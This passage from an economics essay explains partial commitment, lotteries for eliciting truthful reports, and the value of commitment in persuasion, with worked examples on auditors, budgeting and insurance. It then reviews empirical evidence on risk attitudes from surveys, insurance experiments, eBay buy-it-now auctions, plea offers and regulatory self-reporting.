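The rule in this example is informative but harmful, since it gives each type the action that suits the other type. If 40% of agents are the high type and the principal's loss is the squared distance from the state (1 for high, 0 for low), her expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.24 without communication.

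She can reduce the damage by using discretion less often. If the rule binds with probability χ, the report it favours must be worth more to the agent, when the rule binds, by

((1 − χ) / χ) × the largest difference in his utility that her free choices can make.

This amount shrinks to zero as χ approaches 1, so the rule can come very close to the best one under full commitment.

In the budgeting problem with a square-root agent, suppose the state is 1 with probability 0.4. The best fully committed rule answers a report of "1" with a lottery between the actions 2/3 and 0, and a report of "0" with a sure action of 0.32. Both are worth 0.566 to the agent. If the principal keeps discretion in 1% of cases, she should make the lottery worth 0.010 less by cutting the chance of 2/3 from 0.693 to 0.681. The agent's expected loss from reporting "1" when the rule binds then equals the expected gain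 when it doesn't, provided that the report fully reveals the state.

| How often the rule binds | Chance of 2/3 after "1" | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always, with honesty assumed | 0.69 | 0.215 |
| 99% | 0.68 | 0.217 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 0.226 |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.237 |
| 85% | 0.48 | 0.248 |

In every row but the first, honest reporting is the only equilibrium in which agents use both reports. The scheme's loss is lower than the uninformed loss of 0.24 if the rule binds at least 89% of the time.

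The small adjustment to the lottery is essential. If the principal kept discretion in 1% of cases but left both answers worth 0.566, which report was better would depend only on her free choices. Every agent would want to send the report she took as a sign of state 1, so neither report could indicate that state. Iakovlev proves that any fixed plan fails in this way as χ approaches 1, and that the principal then earns no more than she could without commitment.

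She must also know the agent's utility very precisely. If it is a^0.49 instead of a^0.5, the rule with 1% discretion favours "0" by 0.014 instead of 0.010. Her free choices cannot offset the larger difference, so everyone reports "0". If it is a^0.51, the rule favours "0" by only 0.006, and equilibria that reveal less become possible. With 10% discretion, the same errors would be small relative to the required difference of 0.111, but she would gain almost nothing from the scheme. She could also aim for a slightly smaller difference and accept less information.

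### Two messages, and more than two states

Iakovlev's general results concern what he calls polarising reports, which make the agent's utility from the principal's free choices differ as much as possible. Under his assumptions, two messages are always enough to achieve the best guarantee. Additional messages give the agent more ways to be uninformative, and any rule with many messages also has an equilibrium that uses only two of them.

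With two states, a truthful answer to a yes-or-no question reveals which one is true. If no other way of answering is equally polarising, the principal can guarantee a payoff as close as she likes to the best she could get under full commitment, as in the budgeting problem.

With three or more states, the principal generally cannot rely on the agent to answer informatively, because different beliefs can lead her to the same action. Consider states 0, ½ and 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a principal who chooses the average state when she is free to choose. Suppose some rule supports an equilibrium in which the agent's three types send the messages A, B and C, and the principal, when free to choose, responds with 0, ½ and 1 respectively.

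Agents could instead send B in states ½ and 1 and in half the cases where the state is 0, and send A in the remaining cases. After B, the three states are equally likely and their average is still ½. After A, she still knows that the state is 0. Both messages are worth the same as before, so this less informative pattern is also an equilibrium, as long as she would respond unfavorably to an unexpected C. Iakovlev uses a similar example to show that a rule that permits full honesty may not ensure it.

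The health insurer faces this limit. Each applicant is equally likely to be any of three risk types, and the question that gives the insurer the best guarantee is whether the applicant is the safest type.

| | No communication | Best guarantee | Full commitment, honesty assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | None | "Are you the safest type?" | "Which type are you?" |
| Insurer's payoff | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
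| Applicant's utility | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

Iakovlev's printed formulas for this example give the insurer about 0.02 more in each column, so the differences between columns hardly change. The guarantee secures about a third of the potential gain, and applicants are much worse off. Those who answer "yes" face the highest premium more than half the time and a much lower one otherwise.

In a variant, the insurer has no use for lotteries when it knows that an applicant is the safest type. The middle type then also answers "yes" 15.5% of the time. Iakovlev reports a guarantee of 0.24, compared with 0.238 without communication and 0.29 under full commitment, so almost all of the gain depends on how applicants choose to answer.

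### What the guarantee assumes

The auditor cannot use this remedy. Her free choice jumps from 0 to 1 when her belief in high standards passes one half, so reports can be fully polarising without being fully informative. For instance, all banks with high standards and two thirds of those with low standards might say "yes". High and low standards are then equally likely after a "yes", and she earns 0.5 whatever score she gives. The other 20% of banks say "no", and she earns at most 1 from each. Her average payoff is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, which is what she earned without communication. The result for two states holds only if the principal's free choice changes gradually with her belief.

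Iakovlev also assumes that the agent could not gain from communication without any commitment, and that a principal not bound by a commitment responds to an unexpected message with the action the agent likes least. But the most important assumption is in the definition of equilibrium, which excludes cases where all types of agent send the same message. Partial commitment alone does not rule out such cases.

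In the first example, everyone reporting "high" is an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. If the principal's free choice is then 0.4, each agent gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. An agent who switched to "low" would get at most 0.5, even if she took it as proof that he was the high type, so agents strictly prefer to report "high". They are also all better off than in the informative equilibrium, where they get 0.5. In the budgeting problem with 1% discretion, everyone can likewise report "0", which gives each agent 0.567 instead of 0.560. The principal's expected loss is then 0.246, slightly more than if she had never asked.

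The informative equilibrium is also fragile. It requires her free choices to differ as much as possible, so if even a few agents misreport, the difference shrinks and the report the rule favours becomes strictly better for every agent. As more agents switch to that report, the maximum value of the other report falls.

Iakovlev defends the exclusion by citing experimental evidence from Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang that people seem averse to all sending the same message. He adds that the main results also hold if one excludes only equilibria that convey no information. The guarantee under full commitment would still not improve, because equilibria that convey almost no information would remain. But if people tend to reveal more than they need to, the auditor's original rule also becomes safer, because it relies only on indifferent banks being honest.

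Iakovlev concludes that when an algorithm applies the binding rule and a human official has discretion, full automation never gives the best guarantee, because the possibility of facing the official keeps the agent's reports informative. The algorithm must slightly favour the report that the official would treat as bad news.

### Whether the principal will run the lottery

Partial commitment models the principal's temptation to skip the lottery as a known probability. But the temptation is large when a bank truthfully reports high standards, because the lottery earns the auditor 1/3 on average, while awarding the top score outright would earn her 1. Skipping the lottery would also triple the bank's expected utility, so the bank would not complain.

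The sure score of 1/9 is easier to enforce. The auditor would like to replace it with a 0, but a bank with low standards would object and could point to the announced rule. Cancelling lotteries harms the auditor only later, when other banks hear of it.

An outsider who sees one top score cannot tell whether it came from an honest draw. Crude cheating is easier to detect in a longer record, since with honest draws ten banks in a row would all get the top score only about once in 59,000 times. Moderate cheating is harder to detect. If she awarded the top score 40% of the time instead of a third, the excess would reach two standard errors only after about 200 draws.

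A draw that others can verify would help. It could use a number that neither the auditor nor the bank controls, such as the result of a public lottery held after the bank has reported. Alternatively, the auditor could seal the number 0, 1 or 2 in an envelope and ask the bank to name one of the same numbers, with the bank scoring 1 if the sum is divisible by three. This is less safe because, although neither can control the result alone, they could agree on their numbers in advance, and here both would want to.

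*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how cryptography can replace a trusted third party. The designer first sends a coded message that commits her to a rule. After the player reports, she announces the outcome together with a proof that it follows from that rule. If the rule is random, the proof also covers the draw and will almost certainly fail if she did not draw the outcome faithfully. This holds as long as certain well-studied computational problems are hard and she lacks extraordinary computing power. The method can also keep the rule secret, though the auditor does not need this secrecy.

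A story about Goethe illustrates the risk of relying on a third party. To find out what a poem was worth to his publisher, Goethe left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for a bid. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could bid exactly that amount. Cryptographic proofs avoid this danger, but they only make cheating visible. The auditor still needs a reason to fear being caught, such as a regulator or the loss of future banks' trust.

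### Lotteries that need no promise

A principal who has not committed to a decision rule will randomize between options only if she is indifferent between them. This applies to the lawmaker in Lipnowski and Ravid's example, and assigning her payoffs shows how much she loses without commitment. Suppose a good reform is worth 1 to her, a bad one −3 and the status quo 0, which is consistent with her threshold of 75%.

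If she could commit, she would pass the first reform when the think tank recommended it, and toss a fair coin between the second reform and the status quo when it recommended the second. Both recommendations would be worth 1 to the think tank, so it would be willing to tell the truth. Her expected payoff would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Without commitment she responds in the same way, but the toss is credible only because the think tank sometimes recommends the second reform falsely. These false recommendations leave her indifferent, so she gains nothing when it recommends that reform, and her expected payoff falls to 1/3.

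The think tank also loses from being unable to commit. All the messages it sends must give it the same payoff, so it can join points on its payoff curve only with horizontal lines. Lipnowski and Ravid call the resulting curve the quasiconcave envelope. A sender who can commit can use any straight line, which produces the concave envelope, and the value of commitment is the gap between the two envelopes. The think tank earns 1 by cheap talk (messages that don't directly affect payoffs, sent without commitment) and would earn 5/3 if it could commit.

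### When commitment and randomness go together

In *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, Kamenica and Lin (2025) prove that, with finitely many states and actions, a sender gains from commitment exactly when a committed sender gains from randomising his messages. This holds for all preferences except a set of measure zero, such as those that depend on exact ties. The prosecutor gains from both. His best investigation incriminates some innocent defendants at random, and without commitment the judge would ignore him and always acquit.

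A sender who has no use for randomness does not need commitment. If his best committed plan sends one definite message in each state, then generically the receiver strictly prefers her action after each message, so the sender could occasionally switch messages in some state without changing her responses. No such switch can benefit him, because the plan is already his best. He is therefore sending the message he likes best in every state, and he would do the same without commitment.

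Conversely, suppose the sender can earn the committed payoff by cheap talk. Then, generically, the receiver does not randomise and the sender is never indifferent between two actions in the same state. All the messages he sends in a given state therefore lead to the same action, so he can replace them with a single message.

The theorem links whether commitment and randomising have positive value, but not how large those values are. Kamenica and Lin construct problems in which commitment is very valuable and randomising has almost no value, and others in which the reverse is true. Banning randomising would not make commitment worthless. A committed prosecutor who could not randomise would reveal the truth and win convictions in 30% of cases, rather than none.

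They also show that, with n actions, a sender gains nothing from commitment for at least 1/nⁿ of all possible preferences. The share approaches this minimum as the number of states grows. The minimum is 1/4 for two actions and 1/27 for three.

*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) finds that a sender whose messages are verifiable can achieve the best outcome possible with commitment, without actually having commitment, only if that outcome leads to a single action in almost every state.

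The equivalence does not hold for a principal who commits to actions. She needs commitment to run a lottery unless she is indifferent between the outcomes, but she may also need it for a rule without one. For example, when she caps a biased agent's choices, an agent who picks an action below the cap reveals the state, and the principal would then prefer a lower action.

*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a condition that does apply to principals. If the agent has finitely many pure strategies and the principal's payoff changes continuously as she slightly alters her best rule, she can achieve the same payoff without commitment. So commitment is valuable only if some tiny change to the rule would cause a sudden loss. In the audit, for example, if the auditor cuts the sure score slightly below 1/9, every bank reports high standards and her payoff drops from 0.667 to about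 0.533.

One of Hancart's examples, with numbers filled in, shows the same thing when some agents have evidence. There are three actions, and all agents prefer higher-numbered ones. The principal earns 2, 4 and 5 from actions 1, 2 and 3 with 40% of agents, and 1, −0.25 and −1 with the other 60%. The agents in the 60% group can prove their type but may hide the proof, and they value the actions at 0, 0.75 and 1.

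Her best single action is 2, which earns her 1.45. If she instead promises action 2 to anyone who shows the proof and a lottery with a 75% chance of action 3 and a 25% chance of action 1 to everyone else, she earns 1.55. If she raised the chance of action 3 even slightly, all agents would hide the proof and her payoff would drop to about 1.4. Without commitment, she would respond to the proof with action 1, so agents would show it only if action 1 was all they could get by hiding it. She could then earn at most 1.45.

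A small loss of credibility can have an equally abrupt effect. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022), a country's leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest 0, 1 or 2. With some probability the leader can secretly choose what the report says. Otherwise the bank is independent and follows the announced method. If the bank is always independent, the firm invests 1.5 on average. If it is independent with probability two thirds, the leader has to commission a fully revealing report to be believed, and average investment falls to 1.33. The firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the official report now contains more bad news. If the probability of independence falls even slightly below two thirds, no report can persuade the firm to invest 2, and average investment drops to 1.

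## Whether people dislike risk in the way the theory needs

A small error about the agent's attitude to risk can upset a scheme as abruptly as a small loss of credibility. The auditor designed her menu, a one-in-three chance of the top score or a sure 1/9, for a bank with square-root utility. If the bank's utility is a^k, its choice depends on k:

| k | Sure score worth as much as the lottery | What the bank chooses |
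|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.064 | Always the sure 1/9 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | Either |
| 0.6 | 0.160 | Always the lottery |

The first and last banks do not differ greatly in how much they dislike risk. They would accept sure scores of 0.18 and 0.32, respectively, in place of an even chance of 1 or 0. But each makes the same choice whatever its standards, so the auditor learns nothing about those standards from its report. If half of all banks have k = 0.4, half have k = 0.6, and k is unrelated to standards, the auditor learns only which banks tolerate more risk. She then earns 0.556, less than the 0.6 she gets without asking.

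However, the menu works well if banks with high standards have k = 0.6 and the others have k = 0.4. Each bank then strictly prefers the answer meant for it, and the principal earns the full 0.667. If only a share s of each type has the matching k, she earns 0.444 + 0.222s, so she gains from asking only if s is above 70%. The benefit of asking therefore depends on how closely risk tolerance correlates with what the principal wants to know.

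### A survey of students

Miller and colleagues looked for such a link by surveying 339 students. The students were master's and doctoral students of public policy at Harvard, and undergraduates in economics, psychology and finance at the University of Zurich.

To measure risk tolerance, researchers asked students to imagine a coin toss that would either double their yearly income or cut it by x%. The students accepted or rejected the bet at several values of x, then named the largest loss they would risk. The average answer was 26%, close to the 23% an earlier study had found.

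In the other questions, students imagined a windfall, either finding a note worth 50 dollars or Swiss francs or receiving 500,000. They said whether they would benefit more or less than a peer with similar income and wealth, on a five-point scale from "a lot more" to "a lot less". The paper describes the larger windfall as a lottery win, but in the printed questionnaire it is an inheritance from an unknown relative.

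Students who would risk larger losses also tended to say that they would benefit more, which is the direction of correlation that the budgeting scheme needs. The rank correlation had a p-value of 0.05 for the question about the small windfall (275 students) and below 0.01 for the large one (232 students). But the paper reports p-values and not the size of the correlations, and a statistically significant correlation can still be far too weak to sort people reliably.

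The answers are also hypothetical, and students may not know how much their peers enjoy money. A confident person might claim both to accept large risks and to benefit more than others. Miller and colleagues acknowledge such biases, as well as possible differences in wealth. They argue that wealth differences should work against their result, since poorer people tend to gain more from extra money and to tolerate less risk. This is a reasonable defence against the objection about wealth, but it does not address the bias from confidence. The survey also concerns personal windfalls, so it does not show whether productive divisions of a firm tolerate uncertain budgets better than unproductive ones.

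### How well anyone can measure risk tolerance

A principal who wants to tune a lottery needs a measure of risk attitude that gives consistent results over time and across kinds of decisions. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 358 measures, using data on 579,114 people. The measures fall into three groups. Propensity measures record how willing people say they are to take risks, frequency measures record how often they say they do risky things such as smoking, and behavioural measures record their choices between gambles or in similar tasks.

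| | Reliability | Average correlation with other measures in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Reliability here is the share of the variation between people that is not random error. It is lowest for choices between gambles, which are the choices the theory of lotteries is about. Three quarters of the variation in a typical behavioural measure is random error.

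Across all pairs of measures, the average correlation was 0.17. If two measures are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.17 means that someone above the median on one has only a 55% chance of being above the median on the other. Correlations between measures from different groups were about 0.1 or lower.

Noise explains part of this. Even if two measures capture the same trait, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For two typical behavioural measures this limit is 0.25, not far above their actual average correlation of 0.20. For a behavioural and a propensity measure the limit is 0.39, so a correlation of 0.1 suggests that the two capture largely different things. Bagaïni and colleagues also find that reliability accounts for less than 1% of the variation in correlations between measures. Whether two measures belong to the same group and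 concern the same domain, such as investment or health, matters much more.

A bank's past investments, or its manager's answers to a questionnaire, may therefore be poor predictors of how it would choose between a sure score and a gamble. The auditor would do better to observe many choices very similar to the one she plans to offer. The noise does not undermine the students' survey in the same way, because random errors in measuring risk tolerance would weaken a correlation with windfall benefits rather than create one.

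### Why small stakes are a problem

If we take the students' average answer at face value, it describes someone who is just willing to risk 26% of their income for an even chance of doubling it. That person's coefficient of relative risk aversion is about 2.8, assuming it is constant, which is far higher than the one half of square-root utility. Yet with an income of $30,000, the same person would pay only about 47 cents to avoid an even chance of winning or losing $100, because a smooth utility curve is almost straight over a small enough range.

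Many people turn down small gambles that are slightly in their favour. The economist Matthew Rabin argued in 2000 that expected utility theory cannot explain this by the curvature of utility without absurd consequences. Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth. For them, gaining $110 adds no more utility than losing $100 takes away. If their utility is concave, a dollar at the top of this $210 range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to them as a dollar at the bottom.

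The refusal holds at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar shrinks by at least this factor with each further $210. Adding up these shrinking values shows that even an infinite gain is worth no more than 2,310 times the value of one dollar at present wealth. As wealth falls, dollars become more valuable at the same rate, so losing $1,700 takes away more value than any gain could add. This person would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,700 or gaining any sum. Rabin's tighter calculation gives the same result for a loss of $1,000.

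The argument matters for lotteries because many of the stakes a principal controls are small compared with the agent's other resources. Suppose the bank's utility is the square root of its total assets, and a top score increases those assets by a tenth. The auditor then gains from asking only if the probability of high standards is between 49.4% and 50.6%. At 50%, she gains 0.003, compared with 0.125 when the bank's utility is the square root of the score alone.

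Rabin's conclusion does not depend on expected utility theory alone. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) extends similar arguments to general alternatives, so giving up expected utility theory is not enough to avoid the problem. A more promising approach is to assume that people judge a gamble by its own gains and losses, without adding it to everything else they own. The audit example implicitly assumes this by making the bank's utility depend only on its score. The assumption may describe many people well, but a bank that compares the score with its whole business would respond as described in the previous paragraph.

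### Why small risks can matter too much

Insurance shows the opposite failure. Expected utility theory says that a small extra risk should matter little, and people react to it strongly.

In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky (1997) asked 86 Stanford students to imagine owning a house worth $125,000 with a 1-in-200 chance of burning down each year. The median student would pay up to $700 a year for full cover. The researchers then offered a policy with a 1% chance that the insurer would not pay after a fire, depending on the last two digits of the owner's social security number. The median student would pay only $500 for this policy.

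| Respondents | Insurance | Price for full cover | Price with a 1% risk of non-payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 students | Fire, $125,000 house | $700 | $500 |
| The same students | Fire, $250,000 house | $1,300 | $900 |
| 144 students | Car | $100 | $70 |
| 75 money managers | International investment | $1,000 | $750 |

In the last two surveys, the researchers set the price for full cover and asked only about the other price. In every row, people wanted a discount of 25% or more to accept a 1% risk.

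Expected utility theory allows a discount of only about 1% on the risky policy. A student who would pay at most $700 for full cover is indifferent between buying it at that price and having no insurance. By the independence condition, they are just as happy with a 99% chance of full cover at $700 and a 1% chance of no insurance. This mixture covers them 99% of the time, as the risky policy does, for an average price of $693. They pay $700 when covered and nothing otherwise, and replacing this slightly random price with a sure $693 hardly affects them, so they would pay about $693 for the risky policy. Wakker and colleagues calculate the price for twenty risk-averse utility functions, some of them extreme, and the largest discount is 1.4%.

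Their questions were hypothetical, but the pattern also appears with money at stake. In *An Incentive-Compatible Experiment on Probabilistic Insurance* (2020), 181 participants stated what they would pay for contracts with different risks of default, and their offers fell sharply as the risk rose.

Wakker and colleagues explain the discount with prospect theory, in which people use decision weights in place of probabilities and are especially sensitive to losing certainty. The buyer in Chawla and colleagues' model has a related aversion. A 30% discount for a 1% risk is large, but most of the value remains, so it implies much less aversion than the extreme level at which lotteries could greatly raise a seller's revenue.

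If people react strongly to small risks, the budgeting scheme could be far more practical. In the earlier example, the less productive division had utility ln x and chose between a sure budget of 1 and a lottery between 4 and some very small budget. Suppose that both divisions treat a 1% chance of the small budget as if it were 25%, roughly in line with the insurance answers. If one unit is a million dollars, a small budget of $15,625 is then enough to make the less productive division indifferent. The productive division still prefers the lottery, and head office earns a surplus of 3.96 from it, close to the first-best of 4. If the divisions instead treated probabilities as they are, the same small budget would need a 25% chance, and the surplus would be 3.12.

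But head office must now know the decision weight as well as the utility function. If the weight on a 1% chance is 9% instead of 25%, the small budget has to be about 82 cents. If the less productive division does not distort probabilities, it values the lottery with $15,625 as much as a sure $3.8 million, so it will claim to be productive.

### When people like a long shot

The same theory has an awkward implication for the auditor. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated how a typical person in their experiments weighed chances of a gain. A chance p received the weight

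w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61),

and the utility of a gain x was x^0.88. The next table applies these estimates to a chance of the top score.

| Chance of a 1, otherwise 0 | Equivalent sure score, square-root utility | Equivalent sure score, Tversky and Kahneman's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
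| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

This person dislikes giving up certainty but enjoys a long shot, as buyers of lottery tickets do, so no single degree of risk aversion describes both attitudes. If offered the auditor's original menu, they would always choose the lottery, which is worth 0.29 to them, over the sure 1/9.

The auditor could still use their attitude to risk, but she would have to reverse her menu. She could offer a 3% chance of the top score for a report of "low" and a sure 0.07 for "high". Both are worth about the same to the agent, and if he tells the truth she earns 0.611. That is a gain of 0.011 over not asking, about a sixth of what she gains from a bank with square-root utility. The lottery is now attached to the report that received a sure score under the original rule, so an auditor who misjudges the shape of the agent's preferences may attach the risk to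 the wrong report.

### Paying to skip an auction

In online auctions, researchers can observe people choosing between certainty and a gamble with their own money. In 2000, eBay began letting sellers add a "buy-it-now" price. The first active bidder can pay it and end the auction, or place a lower bid, which removes the option and starts ordinary bidding.

*The Buy-it-now Option, Risk Aversion, and Impatience in an Empirical Model* (Ackerberg, Hirano and Shahriar, 2006) uses data on 3,245 auctions of used laptops, collected in the summer of 2005. Of these auctions, 1,002 had a buy-it-now price, and buyers accepted it in about 22% of them. Those buyers paid $375 on average, while the average sale price was about $355 both in auctions with the option and in those without it. The difference of about $20 fits the idea that some people pay extra for certainty, but the laptops that sold at the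 buy-it-now price may have been better.

After adjusting for differences between auctions, sellers and laptops, Ackerberg and colleagues find that a buy price is associated with about $29 more revenue. Without that adjustment, sellers who offered a buy price took in less on average, roughly $200 compared with $320, because only 57% of their auctions ended in a sale, compared with about 90% of the others. They also set much higher minimum bids, averaging $326 compared with $94. Since sellers chose both prices themselves, the adjusted figure is weak evidence about the effect of offering a buy price. Ivanova-Stenzel and Kröger (2023), in *Risk, Reward and Uncertainty*, report that experience counteracts a bias in sellers' behaviour in such auctions.

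Laboratory auctions remove some of these difficulties, but their results are mixed. A well-chosen buy price can raise revenue substantially when bidders know what the item is worth to them. In other experiments, a buy price lowers revenue, partly because bidders hesitate to bid above it even after the option to buy at that price is gone.

A buyer who pays extra to skip the auction may be impatient rather than risk-averse. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0.8 and expects one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, the buyer's average net gain is 0.32, so a patient, risk-neutral buyer would pay up to 0.48 to have the item at once. A patient buyer who is risk-averse, with square-root utility, would pay up to 0.57. But so would a risk-neutral buyer who discounts the delayed outcome of the auction by 29%.

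The two explanations predict different prices when the gamble changes. A buyer with a value of 0.4 would pay up to 0.37 if risk-averse, but only 0.34 if impatient. Ackerberg, Hirano and Shahriar (2017) use this kind of difference in *Identification of time and risk preferences in buy price auctions*. They prove that data on such auctions can reveal bidders' attitudes to both risk and delay if buy prices, minimum bids and auction lengths vary enough for reasons unrelated to the bidders. For instance, a longer auction delays the outcome, while a higher minimum bid makes the gamble worse without adding delay.

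Their method assumes that all bidders have the same utility function and impatience, and differ only in how much they value the item. It could help a principal like the auditor, whose agents share the same attitude to risk. But head office needs to know how risk tolerance differs between types, and the method assumes that it doesn't.

Estimates from ordinary auctions also depend on the model of risk. Firms bidding for timber from US national forests spread their bids across tree species, which suggests they dislike risk. But Li, Lu and O’Keefe (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of an Auction Model with Dual Risk-Averse Bidders*, find mild risk-seeking in timber sales when they use a model in which bidders distort probabilities and value money in proportion to its amount.

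### Plea offers

A prosecutor who offers a reduced sentence for a guilty plea also gives the defendant a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. If the guilty accept and the innocent refuse, their choices reveal private information, but risk aversion need not be the reason they choose differently.

Suppose a conviction at trial carries a ten-year prison sentence, and the chance of conviction is 80% for the guilty and 30% for the innocent. If defendants are risk-neutral, the guilty would accept a plea offer of up to eight years and the innocent up to three, so an offer of five years separates them. Now suppose the harm from a sentence rises with the square of its length, which makes defendants risk-averse. The limits become 8.9 and 5.5 years, so the innocent also accept five years. An offer of seven years still separates the two groups because their odds of conviction differ. Risk aversion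 only moves the limits, and it leads innocent people to plead guilty if the prosecutor ignores it.

In a 2013 experiment, Lucian Dervan and Vanessa Edkins accused students of cheating on a logic test, though only some had. The students could confess and give up their payment for taking part, or face a disciplinary board that, the researchers said, found most students guilty. About 89% of the guilty students confessed, but so did 56% of the innocent ones. The innocent students' confessions show how attractive a certain, mild penalty can be, but they do not measure risk aversion. A risk-neutral student who expected the board to convict might also confess, and some students may have wanted to get the matter over with.

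The gap between the two groups needs another explanation. If both expected the same odds and cared only about the penalty, they would have the same limit and no offer could separate them, just as no menu of scores gives the two kinds of bank different preferences. Innocent students may have expected better odds or disliked confessing to something they had not done. Avishalom Tor, Oren Gazal-Ayal and Stephen Garcia reported in 2010 that innocent participants were less willing than guilty ones to accept a plea offer, even at the same odds of conviction, which supports the second reason. Reluctance to make false statements would also help the auditor, because an otherwise indifferent bank would then tell the truth.

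### Reporting one's own violations

Regulators offer a similar choice when they reduce the fine for a firm that reports its own violation. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed such schemes in 1994. Suppose a regulator inspects 10% of firms and fines the violators it finds $1,000 each. If it also lets a violator report and pay slightly less than $100, even a risk-neutral violator will report. The expected penalty hardly changes, so the scheme deters violations about as well as before. The regulator can also save money by inspecting only firms that have not reported. Risk-averse violators benefit too, because they exchange an uncertain fine for a certain one.

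Firms that have done nothing wrong have no reason to pay, because an inspection would clear them. The scheme separates them from violators because an inspection has different consequences for each group, and it would work without risk aversion. Risk aversion makes it possible to charge more than $100 for a report. With a relative risk aversion of 2.8 and resources of $30,000, a violator would pay up to about $104. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses, which give a 10% chance a weight of 17%, imply about $134.

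A regulator could find out which figure is closer by changing the gamble but not its average, for example by inspecting half of all firms and fining violators $200. Risk-neutral violators would be as willing to report as before, while those who had paid extra to avoid a rare, large fine would now pay less.
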